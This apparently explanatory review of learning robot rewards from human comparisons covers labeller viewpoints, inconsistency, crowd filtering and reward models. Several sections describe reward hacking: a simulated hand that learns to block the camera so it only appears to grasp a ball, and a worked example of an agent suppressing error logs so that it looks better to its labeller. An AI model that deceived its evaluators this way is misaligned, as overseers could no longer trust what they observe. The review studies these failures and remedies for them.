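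On three simulated robots, SP3O with a suitable clip length beat three other methods that don't use a reward model when runs were long. Assmus and colleagues didn't compare it with a method that does use one. A program gave all the answers. For runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 20, their settings imply 225,000 pairs over all of training, each judged 50 times, or about 11 million answers. SP3O needs fresh comparisons throughout training because it has no reward model to score new behaviour. The researchers therefore recommend it when feedback is easy to obtain, for example from another AI system.

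## The robot hand that only seemed to grasp: what the camera leaves out

The preference models in the delivery-van study differ on how people weigh the events in a clip, but they all assume that people can see those events. In 2017, OpenAI reported a case in which people could not. Labellers judged videos of an agent trying to grasp objects with a simulated robot hand, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand only appeared to be holding it.

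OpenAI describes the case in a few sentences and gives no figures. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, add that the object was a ball and that the illusion only sometimes worked.

### How the illusion arises in training

The agent can learn to look as if it is grasping the ball without knowing that a camera or a labeller exists. Early in training, the hand moves almost at random, and in some clips it happens to pass between the camera and the ball. In a flat image, this looks more like a grasp than a hand waving in empty space does, so labellers tend to prefer these clips. The reward model then gives more reward to similar hand positions, and the agent moves the hand there more often. Later, labellers compare clips that both show the hand in front of the ball, and they choose the more convincing one. Repeating this process improves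 the illusion just as it would improve a real grasp.

Faking a grasp is also easier than grasping, so it earns more reward early in training. Suppose a clip earns 1 if it looks like a grasp and 0 otherwise. If an untrained hand grasps the ball in one attempt out of ten, trying to grasp earns 0.1 on average. If hovering in front of the ball convinces labellers six times out of ten, it earns 0.6. The agent would have to get much better at grasping before grasping earned more, and it gets no practice while it hovers.

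A reward model can reward a hand that only seems to grasp a ball, even if the model's input shows that the hand isn't holding it. In the 2017 robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues had the model calculate rewards from the robot's observations and actions, not from the video that people watched. Those inputs can show whether the hand is around the ball or in front of it. But the model learns to predict the labellers' answers, so if they approve of both positions, it rewards both. Fresh comparisons usually ended the exploitation that Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen reward models, but they cannot end this one while labellers keep approving of false grasps, because they only make the model better at predicting the labellers' mistake.

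OpenAI drew thick white lines in the video, which made depth easier to estimate. The company writes that this dealt with "this particular problem", but doesn't say whether the agent later found another way to fool evaluators. Accurate lines are easy to draw in a simulator, which stores the position of every object, but somebody first had to notice that the hand wasn't holding anything.

### What else a video does not show

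The clips also don't show motor force, so Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty for it from their 2017 robot tasks. This made the benchmark fairer, but left nothing to discourage the robots from using their motors violently, which matters more for a real robot than for a simulated one. The labels may even encourage force by accident, because if the faster robots in the clips also use more force, a reward model that receives the motor commands can learn to reward force itself, much as one of Tien and colleagues' reward models learned to reward spinning.

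The force of a touch is just as hard to see. For a second or two, a gripper that holds an egg safely looks the same as one that is about to crack it. Some researchers use other sensors for this or similar reasons. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mentions TaRL, which estimates a robot's progress from maps of touch-sensor readings.

The decisive event can also happen out of frame or behind an object. To measure how often this happens, Liang and colleagues used 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, such as putting books back on a shelf. Up to three cameras recorded each attempt, and annotators judged whether each camera's view showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the individual views did not, though nearly all of these gave partial evidence. The cameras were the ordinary ones on a public test platform,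 so incomplete views are a normal problem even when no agent has learned to exploit them.

The labellers' "can't tell" button helps when something obviously blocks the view, but not when a hand seems to hold a ball, because the labeller has no reason to doubt the picture. Separately, people can overlook details in plain view.

AI models that judge videos in place of people often have no way to report that evidence is missing. Liang and colleagues tested 27 such judges, including general-purpose models and specialised robot reward models, and none could do so. The judges had to say at each second whether the robot was getting closer to completing the task or further away. Their score averages how well they recognised steps forward and steps back, and 1 is perfect. On the same moments of the same attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.62 with a sufficient view and 0.56 with a reduced one. The largest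 drop was about 0.13, for a small general-purpose model and for a specialised one. When the picture showed nothing of the task, most judges that compared two images at a time still reported progress.

### A labeller who sees only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the problem mathematically. In their model, the labeller sees an observation o, such as a video or a log file, that may fit several different rollouts. The labeller has a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability that rollout s′ produced the observation. If G(s′) is the true total reward of a rollout, then a rollout s that produces observation o appears to be worth

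G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over all rollouts. The labeller then compares these apparent values according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

A learning program that assumes the labeller sees everything will mistake the apparent values for the true ones. With unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs up to an added constant, and the agent then learns the policy with the highest apparent value. Two measures describe how this can go wrong:

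- The overestimation error of a rollout is G_obs − G if the rollout looks better than it is, and zero otherwise.
- The underestimation error is G − G_obs if the rollout looks worse than it is, and zero otherwise.

Lang and colleagues average both errors over a policy's rollouts and compare the policy with the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and looks better to the labeller. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but is truly worse, because it gives up too much real performance to make a good impression. The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A robot would do the same if it stopped to turn every object towards the camera.

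Neither definition mentions intent. Both depend only on what the policy does and on what the labeller believes.

The researchers proved that at least one of the two must occur whenever training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof assumes that each rollout always produces the same observation. Simple arithmetic shows why the result holds. For any policy,

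apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error.

The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so the left side of the equation is larger for the trained policy. The right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

### An example with numbers

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and the labeller reads the log, which plays the role of the camera. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log looks as if the agent had stopped after the driver. Hiding a failure subtracts a further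 1, because the labeller would object to it.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the labeller thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The true value of a hidden failure is 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, and the value of stopping is 1, so the labeller values such a log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value | Apparent value |
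|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks best to the labeller, so the agent learns to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. It happens even though the labeller already assumes a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. The agent would learn to log errors only if the labeller put that chance above 5/6, or about 83%, because a silent log would then look worse than an open failure, which is worth −4.

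More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. If the labeller is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, stopping appears to be worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. Openly trying to install CUDA is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the labeller values it correctly. The agent therefore engages in overjustification by attempting an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it has nothing to hide.

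Lang and colleagues confirmed these predictions by training agents on answers from a synthetic labeller, but the tests used tiny problems and a labeller that followed their formula exactly. Real people do not calculate averages over all possible rollouts, as the formula assumes. The researchers argue that this assumption is optimistic, because people who reason less well will probably cause problems at least as bad. Lang and Forré also cite some evidence from people, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback misled evaluators with little time or expertise into overrating their answers.

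If a labeller knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, apparent and true value would be the same, but the labeller would not need recordings to judge the policy.

### What more comparisons can and cannot settle

One could try to correct the error by building a model of what the labeller can see and believe into the learning program. The program would then look for a reward function that explains the answers of someone who isn't sure whether a silent log means the agent stopped, instead of assuming that it does. Lang and colleagues worked out when this is enough to recover the true reward.

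The labeller's answers reveal the average value of each observation under their belief, up to a constant, and nothing more. Let D(s) be the difference between the total rewards that two candidate reward functions give to rollout s. Comparisons cannot tell the candidates apart if the average

Σ B(s | o) × D(s)

is the same for every observation o. If this happens only when D itself is the same for every rollout, comparisons determine the total rewards up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. Otherwise, an ambiguity remains however many comparisons people make.

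The CUDA example has such an ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the labeller thinks both cases are equally likely. The true reward for success is 10 in both, but a reward function that gives 0 for success with error logging and 20 for success without it has the same average. The labeller would give the same answers under either function, but the second gives the agent a strong incentive to suppress errors.

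In a second example, the values can be worked out without ambiguity. An agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, a package called NumPy. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so it looks as if the agent skipped it. The value of Python alone can be inferred from the labeller's answers about other logs. Suppose this is 1, and a log with no NumPy message has an average value of 3.5 when the labeller believes there is a 50% chance that NumPy was installed. The silent installation must then be worth 6, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5.

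The researchers tested four settings of these two examples. The standard method did not find the best policy in any of them. A program with the correct model of the labeller's view found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the setting from the table above, the program still learned to hide errors. Modelling the labeller correctly can even do harm, because when there is ambiguity, some of the reward functions that fit the answers lead to worse behaviour than the standard method does.

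It is also hard to know what somebody believes. Lang and colleagues proved that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. But people watching a robot don't form probabilities over everything that might have happened, and their beliefs differ.

Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs with a short list of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". If a labeller approves of a clip because they believe the hand is holding the ball, the program should credit holding the ball and not the hand's actual position. This can work even when the labeller misjudges some clips. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If the evaluator recognises no flaw in any of the code, the scores contain no information about flaws, and a program could learn a reward that favours flaws. If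 the evaluator also scores code that has the same features as the piece with the missed flaw, but notices the flaw this time, the difference between the two scores shows how much the evaluator dislikes flaws.

In the robot hand example, labellers would have to see at least one clip in which they recognise that the hand is only in front of the ball, and the program would need to be told which clips those were. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could provide this information by estimating what people believe, but their paper contains no experiments.

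### The same robot in virtual reality and on a screen

How much people's answers depend on the view is a question for experiments. de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, showed 31 people a simulated wheeled robot that drove around boxes and past a standing person. Each pair of recordings showed two routes with the same start and goal. Every participant judged the same 25 pairs in three ways, in random order:

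- in virtual reality, from the position of the standing person
- on a screen, in a video from above
- on a screen, in a video from the standing person's point of view

This gave 2,325 answers. Participants saw the two routes one after the other and could not replay them.

People chose the same route in virtual reality as in the video from above 69% of the time, and they agreed with their virtual reality choices equally often when they watched the first-person video. Their choices from the two videos matched 67% of the time. These rates are low, since random answers would match half the time. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the medium and that researchers shouldn't mix media when collecting comparisons.

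The numbers don't establish how much of the disagreement the medium caused, because nobody judged a pair twice in the same medium. A person who picks their favourite route in each pair 81% of the time, whatever the medium, would give the same answer twice with a probability of 0.81² + 0.19² = 0.69. The three figures are also nearly equal, although virtual reality and the first-person video show the robot from the same place. This suggests that ordinary inconsistency explains much of the disagreement.

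The direction of the changes is better evidence that the view matters. When people changed their minds, they tended to choose shorter, straighter routes on the screen than in virtual reality, and these sometimes passed closer to the standing person. A robot heading towards you may feel closer in a headset than on a monitor. The researchers didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant, because they hadn't controlled how the routes in each pair differed.

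They also trained a policy on the answers from each view. The policy from virtual reality kept the largest average distance from the person, at 1.33 metres, compared with 1.28 for the first-person video and 1.20 for the view from above. The policy from the first-person video was overly cautious, and its paths were 5.4 metres long, compared with 4.9 for the others. These differences are small, partly because the learned reward had a weight of only 20%, with the rest coming from a hand-written reward for reaching the goal quickly and without collisions. Some of the differences could also be due to chance, since they trained only one policy per view.

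Participants clearly favoured virtual reality. About 81% ranked it first for usefulness, and 91% ranked it first as the interface they would want to use, a question on which nobody ranked the first-person video first. The video from above came second for usefulness, perhaps because it shows distances directly, whereas a first-person video shows them only through perspective. Participants also felt more confident in their judgements in virtual reality than with either video, but no interface was significantly easier to use. Confidence and enjoyment don't prove that the judgements were more accurate, and the study had no correct answers to compare them with.

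### Watching a real robot

Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, compared people's impressions of a small robot arm in person and on video. The arm moved a piece in a board game, either with slow movements and long pauses or with one part of the movement faster or one pause shorter. Ten people watched it both ways and rated their impressions.

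In person, the arm seemed more alive when it withdrew faster after placing the piece, and more intelligent when it paused for longer before lifting it. On video, neither effect was statistically significant, nor was any other effect on how humanlike, alive or intelligent the arm seemed. A faster withdrawal on video did make people more likely to think that the robot wanted its opponent to capture the piece.

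Tashiro and colleagues conclude that physical presence makes such cues stronger, which they say agrees with earlier research. Their own evidence is weak. Each person gave seven ratings, and there were six changes to the movement, so a full comparison involves 42 tests for each medium. About two of the 42 would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. They report two significant results in person and one on video. The ratings also measured the robot's apparent character, not how well it did the task. The finding matters most for goals such as moving politely or reassuringly, where the impression is part of the task.

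### Ways to show labellers more

Additional cameras address the robot hand problem most directly, because a side view would show the gap between hand and ball. Theory supports this, since labellers' comparisons determine the best policy if they see everything that matters. However, watching several views of each clip takes people more time, and they also have to look at the right one.

Additional cameras can also help automatic judges, depending on how the judges receive the images. In Liang and colleagues' tests, five judges with a separate input for each camera all improved. One went from 0.48 to 0.57 on the score described above. With two additional cameras, all five scored higher with a poor main view than with a sufficient view alone. A judge that received all views as tiles in one image did not improve. The choice of main camera still affected the answers, so these judges didn't combine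 the views perfectly.

If the hand seems to hold the ball in one view but clearly doesn't in another, a judge should count the attempt as a failure, but averaging the two scores would give a half-success. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) describes a reward model that processes views from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist together. On three tasks with real cups, it estimated the robot's progress with an average error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.103 for a model that averaged across the two cameras. But the recordings were demonstrations of the tasks, and the "correct" progress simply rose with time. The test therefore shows that the model's timing was more accurate, but doesn't show whether a second camera exposes false successes.

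Additional cues, such as OpenAI's white lines, take up almost none of the labeller's time. They work best when somebody already knows which quantity the video leaves out. A new illusion needs a new cue, and outside a simulator the cue depends on measurements that can be wrong.

A readout could show labellers the force at the gripper or the joints. People respond to such numbers. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study, displaying a clip's partial return or regret strongly changed their answers. But if a sensor measures the quantity, a programmer can put it straight into the reward, as Brown and colleagues did with motor force and de Heuvel and colleagues did with collisions and jerky movements. Adding force to the reward is simpler when less of it is always better. A readout is more useful when the right amount depends on the situation, as with an egg and a jar lid, and nobody can state the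 rule.

People who judge the behaviour in person can walk around the robot, hear its motors and check whether the object is really in its hand, without relying on a camera. But thousands of comparisons in person would take far too long, and an untrained robot may be dangerous to stand near. It is more practical to have people judge a small sample of rollouts both in person and on video, and count how often their answers change. Showing some pairs twice on video would separate the effect of the camera from the labellers' ordinary inconsistency.

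## The pick-and-place study: missed details, shifting criteria and fatigue

A better view of the robot helps only if labellers notice what it shows. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) had people compare videos of a simulated robot arm moving cans and explain their choices, then built a labelling interface to address the problems they found.

### How twelve people made up their minds

The arm had to pick up one of six cans from a table and place it in a bin. Twelve people aged 19 to 28, most of whom knew little about robotics, compared 36 pairs of recordings on a screen modelled on the one used in the 2017 study. They then watched a video of their own session and described what they had been thinking. Labelling took 15 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair. The contractors in the 2017 study needed 3 to 5 seconds, but they saw shorter clips and had instructions on what to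 look for.

Lyu and colleagues sorted the participants' criteria into safety (such as collisions), efficiency (such as the time taken) and quality of movement (such as smoothness). Everyone put safety or efficiency first, and most considered their criteria in order of importance.

People found it hard to settle on an order because they didn't yet know what the robot could do. One man considered it essential that the arm didn't knock the can over, because he assumed it would then fail to pick the can up. Later he saw the arm push a can over and grab it anyway, and he changed the priority he gave to collisions. His goal may have stayed the same while his belief about fallen cans changed, but a reward model that treats all his answers alike would fit the early and late ones as contradictory judgements about collisions. Other participants didn't know what was normal. For example, many found it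 hard to judge whether a path was long because they didn't know how much the paths varied.

People also missed things that the video did show. One participant did not notice a slight collision between the can and the table. In a later test, the researchers asked 21 people who had used an ordinary labelling screen which features they had overlooked. Nobody had overlooked collisions altogether, but eight had overlooked the angle between the gripper and the can, seven where the gripper held the can, and six how long the task took. Most had also overlooked contact force and power use, which no video shows.

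Participants' attention also suffered. Three of the twelve described boredom or mental exhaustion, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". Many participants kept asking how many pairs were left. This evidence comes from interviews, and the researchers did not measure whether answers got worse during a session.

### A screen that points out differences

The new screen uses software that measures eleven features of each recording, such as collisions, path length and smoothness. It adds four kinds of help:

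- Buttons mark important moments, such as a collision or the can's highest point. Clicking one replays the moment in a loop, in both videos if both contain it.
- A chart for each recording shows its most unusual feature, which is the one furthest from the average in standard deviations. If recordings take 6 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, one that takes 7.5 seconds is 3 standard deviations away.
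- The software groups similar recordings and starts with pairs from different groups, so that people see the range of possible behaviour before they have to make fine distinctions.
- After the first 15 pairs, and then after every 10, the software repeats an earlier pair. It praises labellers who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who don't.

Forty-two new participants tested the system. Half used the new screen, and half used an ordinary one with two videos and a progress bar. Each person labelled 105 different pairs and 10 repeated ones.

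| | Ordinary screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Mental load (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own answers (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Ease of establishing criteria (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.62 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The differences in mental load and confidence were not statistically significant. Lyu and colleagues suspect that people with the ordinary screen were overconfident, because they felt about as sure of their answers despite contradicting themselves more often.

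The rise in consistency from 79% to 89% understates the improvement in labellers' answers. Suppose a labeller has a usual answer to each pair and gives it with probability q. The probability of answering the same way twice is then q² + (1 − q)². Consistency of 79% corresponds to a q of about 0.88, and 89% to about 0.94, so the new screen halved the share of answers that differed from the labeller's usual one, from about 12% to 6%. This raises the maximum information per answer from 0.47 to 0.67 bits, or by about 43%. But people also took 39% longer, so on this estimate they conveyed about as much information per minute on either screen. The extra time is more worthwhile when there are few recordings to compare than when labellers' time is scarce.

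People can also be consistent for the wrong reason. If the screen highlights path length both times a pair appears, labellers may choose the shorter path both times, even if path length matters little to them. The researchers tested all four kinds of help together, so the results don't show which of them mattered. They also had too few labels to train a reward model, so the test shows that the labels became more consistent, but not that a robot trained on them would behave better.

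### Four causes of conflicting answers

Conflicting answers can have at least four causes, each of which leaves a different pattern:

| Cause | Example with the cans | Pattern in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | A labeller misses a collision or presses the wrong key | The answer usually changes when the pair comes up again |
| One person changes over time | A labeller stops minding fallen cans | Early answers differ from late ones in a consistent direction |
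| People weigh criteria differently | One labeller puts safety first, another speed | Each is consistent, but they disagree with each other |
| Clips are too alike | Two equally smooth grasps take the same time | Answers split about evenly, even for the same person |

Random slips tend to cancel out over many answers. Near-identical clips do little harm, because a good reward model gives them nearly equal totals. The other two causes are harder to deal with, because more answers of the same kind don't remove the conflict and only make the reward model predict a compromise with more confidence, even though that compromise may suit nobody.

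### A cycle that no reward fits

Some sets of answers can't come from any single reward. A labeller could give such a set by preferring the faster recording when it is more than a second faster, and the smoother one otherwise.

| Recording | Time | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 seconds | Very smooth |
| B | 6 seconds | Fairly smooth |
| C | 5 seconds | Jerky |

A and B are only a second apart, so the labeller prefers A, which is smoother. The labeller prefers B to C for the same reason. But C is two seconds faster than A, so the labeller prefers C to A. A reward that fits the first two answers must give A a higher total than C, so it cannot fit the third.

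Such rules are plausible. Most of Lyu and colleagues' participants considered their criteria in order of importance, and labellers for the 2017 hopper task were instructed to compare height only if the distances were roughly equal.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss on these three answers is smallest when all three totals are equal. The reward model then gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, although the labeller was certain each time.

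A group can produce the same cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose three labellers rank the recordings, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two labellers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best fit again gives all three recordings the same total reward, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another, although none of the labellers is indifferent.

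Random slips can also produce cycles, but these will probably disappear if people answer again. The rule about speed and smoothness produces the same cycle every time.

### Simulated mistakes

To test how well learning methods cope with errors, researchers often build the errors into a synthetic labeller. The one in *B-Pref* prefers clip 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))),

where β sets how reliable the labeller is. If the totals differ by 1, the labeller picks the better clip 50% of the time with β = 0, 73% with β = 1 and 95% with β = 3. Errors of this kind are most common when clips are alike. The program can also make four other changes:

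- It reverses a fixed share of answers, such as 10%, however obvious the right answer is.
- It gives earlier steps less weight, as if the labeller mainly remembered the end of the clip. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next, a step ten steps before the end counts only 35% as much as the last one.
- It declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a set amount.
- It skips the pair if neither total reaches a minimum.

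The benchmark study tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method with one change at a time. Both methods performed well with ties and skipped pairs, but they often did poorly when 10% of answers were reversed or β was 1. Label smoothing, a standard technique that keeps a model from becoming too certain of any label, did not help. A 10% error rate is within the range that Ibarz and colleagues observed among their contractors.

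These programs account for labelling mistakes and near-identical clips. But each represents one labeller whose standards never change, so they can't show how a method performs when standards change or people disagree.

### Training and filtering a crowd

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected answers from about 100 paid workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning, and tried to remove inconsistency before training the reward model. In a test on clips of a simulated left turn in traffic, they compared workers' answers with their own. Some workers saw only a description of the task, and others also saw five worked examples. In a third setting, the researchers also filtered the answers by including some pairs they had already labelled and discarding work that fell below a set accuracy on them. Agreement rose with each addition and reached 98%.

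This procedure suits a benchmark, where the researchers decide what counts as good driving. But it counts disagreement with the researchers as error, so a worker who cares more about safety than they do can fail the check, just like one who isn't paying attention.

The filtered answers were good enough to train useful policies. On three driving tasks, agents succeeded 71% of the time with a reward learned from the crowd's answers, 70% with a hand-written reward that combined eight factors, and 63% with a reward learned from synthetic answers. On nine walking and running datasets, scores ran from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. With the best-performing algorithm and a simple reward model, the average score was 73 for the crowd's answers, 74 for synthetic answers and 82 for the benchmark's own reward.

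All these agents learned from stored recordings. As Choi and colleagues warned, cautious algorithms that learn from such data can do well even with a wrong reward, so the agents' scores are weak evidence that the crowd's answers were accurate.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a labeller

A program can learn how much weight to give each person's answers instead of discarding the unreliable ones. Some reward models, such as Zhou and Biyik's, already multiply the reward by a factor β. But using one β for everybody only changes the scale of the reward, since doubling β and halving all rewards leaves every prediction the same.

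In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues give each labeller k a separate value αₖ, which can be negative. Their method, TriTrust, predicts that labeller k prefers clip 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ(R₁ − R₂))).

If clip 1's total is higher by 2, the probability that a labeller prefers it is 0.88 with α = 1, 0.50 with α = 0 and 0.12 with α = −1. The program learns the reward and the α values together. A labeller's α rises if they usually agree with the current reward, moves towards zero if they answer at random, and becomes negative if they consistently disagree. The program reverses the answers of labellers with a negative α, so it can still learn from them.

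However, reversing both the reward and every α leaves all predictions unchanged, so the formula can't determine which side is right. TriTrust starts with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero, which lets the majority set the direction. Hosseini and colleagues tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, random and reversed synthetic labellers. The program found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable labellers outnumbered reversed ones, but learned the opposite of the intended goal when reversed labellers were in the majority. With a reliable majority, starting from a large random reward lowered the success rate to about 57%.

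They also trained policies with four synthetic labellers, one of which always gave the wrong answer. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, agents succeeded about 85% of the time with TriTrust and almost never with PEBBLE. RIME, which filters out suspicious answers, had roughly half TriTrust's success rate. The gaps were smaller when the unreliable labeller answered at random instead of always wrongly.

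In a test with a walking robot and only 500 comparisons, a reversed labeller was more useful than a random one. With two reliable labellers and two random ones, the agent scored 263 when the fifth labeller was also random and 533 when that labeller was reversed.

These tests included no real people, who rarely get everything backwards. Suppose most labellers care about speed and one cares about safety. When the faster recording is also the riskier one, the safety-minded labeller disagrees with the rest. If most pairs are like this, that person's α may become negative, and the program will then treat their objections to collisions as votes for the recordings with collisions. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's answers could override valid minority preferences. A single α also can't describe someone who judges collisions well and smoothness badly, or whose standards change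 halfway through.

### Mixing several reward models

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, address both disagreement between labellers and inconsistency within one. They train four reward models that share part of a neural network, in the hope that each will specialise in a different way of judging. Another part of the network looks at the whole clip and gives each model a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The reward for a step is the weighted average,

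r = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + g₃r₃ + g₄r₄,

where g₁ to g₄ are the weights and r₁ to r₄ the four models' rewards. Without an extra penalty for uneven weights, one model soon took over.

The researchers tested the method on walking and running tasks, using the answers from the *Uni-RLHF* workers. The mixture of reward models scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for a single reward model with the same kind of network. When they added errors by reversing a further 30% of the answers, the mixture kept 88% of its score and the single model kept 74%.

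Another test varied the number of labellers while keeping the number of answers the same. The single model and the mixture did about equally well with answers from 10 people, but with 100 people the single model did much worse, while the mixture hardly changed. This suggests that disagreement between people causes much of the drop in performance and that the mixture reduces that drop.

On robot-arm tasks, the average success rate rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%. The single model was better at opening a door, and a much simpler model was best at closing a window. Yuan, Wang and colleagues say this is because labellers largely agree on what a good attempt at these tasks looks like.

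The weights depend on the clip, so the mixture can apply different standards to different kinds of behaviour, but they don't depend on who is judging. Each clip still gets a single total, so the mixture can't fit the cycle of A, B and C any better than one reward model can. It also has to make the same prediction for two people who disagree about a pair.

### Letting people name what they are comparing

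Many conflicts arise because "Which is better?" combines several questions. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move toast onto a plate with a spatula. In one recording, it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Labellers may find it hard to say which recording is better overall, but they can easily say which is more hygienic and which gets the toast onto the plate.

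*Uni-RLHF* had already had workers compare recordings of a walking robot on five preset qualities, such as speed and how human it looked. In the toast task, Torne and colleagues let labellers name the qualities themselves. The labellers gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs of recordings, using 41 names for qualities. The other three tasks on a real robot used preset lists.

A single reward model takes a recording and the name of a quality, given as text, and predicts a separate total reward for each quality. Bradley-Terry training then works as usual within each quality. Because the model starts from a network already trained on language, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as similar.

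The policy also receives the qualities and their scores as text. During training, the reward model supplies these scores for each recording, so the policy learns which behaviour goes with which scores. Afterwards, a user can request high scores for speed and hygiene, for example, or change the balance without retraining.

The researchers compared this with a version that learned from one overall answer per pair. They gave that version the same number of answers, except in the shorts task. Collecting that many there would have taken too long, so they gave it more labelling time instead. They tested each method 20 times on each task.

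| Task | Success with overall answers | Success with named qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube into a chosen bowl | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 34% | 75% |

The cube task favours named qualities by design, because a user can request a particular bowl only if the policy receives a separate score for each bowl. Without this task, the averages still differ widely, at 39% and 73%.

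Training on separate qualities also let the policy combine behaviours that never occurred together in the data. In a simulated task, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right one. The policy trained on separate qualities placed it on the right peg in about 253 steps, while policies trained on overall answers took more than 390.

Labellers gave answers about named qualities 1.85 times as fast as overall answers, because they could answer several questions after watching a pair once. The toast labellers gave five answers per pair, so at that rate each pair took about 2.7 times as long as a single overall answer (5 / 1.85). Asking several questions per pair saves time when the extra answers are useful, but it doesn't help labellers get through more recordings.

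Naming the quality being judged also shows when a labeller's attention shifts. In the shorts task, people first concentrated on whether each fold happened at all, then paid more attention to wrinkles and the final alignment as the robot improved. If they had given only overall judgements, this shift could have looked like inconsistency. With named qualities, the early answers remain valid because they concern a different quality from the later ones. Labellers can still make mistakes or change their minds about what counts as smooth.

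In the example with recordings A, B and C, naming the qualities removes the cycle. The order is C, B, A for speed and A, B, C for smoothness, and a reward can fit each order. But somebody still has to decide how much smoothness to give up for a faster movement. In Torne and colleagues' method, the person who requests the scores decides this. They leave choosing the scores automatically to future work.

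## Robometer: a general robot reward model trained on comparisons

Most reward models described so far serve a single task, so a new task needs new labels. Collecting those labels on a real robot takes far more time than viewing the attempts, because the robot has to perform each one and somebody has to put the objects back afterwards. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, needed about a day to collect 200 preference rankings for one task, or nearly two and a half minutes per ranking over an eight-hour day. The Atari labellers of 2018 took about five seconds per comparison.

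In one of Tian and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm picked up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle, but the user wanted it to hold the bag by the edges. The researchers used only 20 human rankings to adjust a network already trained to process images. When a person ranks three videos, the network learns to place the best one closer to the second than to the worst. The researchers then use the distances between videos to generate more rankings automatically. They report that this cut the number of human rankings they needed to a fifth.

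A general reward model is meant to work without new labels. It takes a sentence describing the task and a video of the robot, and estimates how well the robot is doing. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million recordings, including many failures.

### How Robometer learns

Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. Robometer takes an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and one or two videos, each reduced to eight frames. The number of frames is fixed so that the model can't use a video's length as a sign of quality.

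For the first video, the model estimates at every frame how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and how likely it is that the robot has finished. If there is a second video, it also predicts which of the two better fulfils the instruction. The training loss adds up the errors in all three:

loss = progress loss + success loss + comparison loss.

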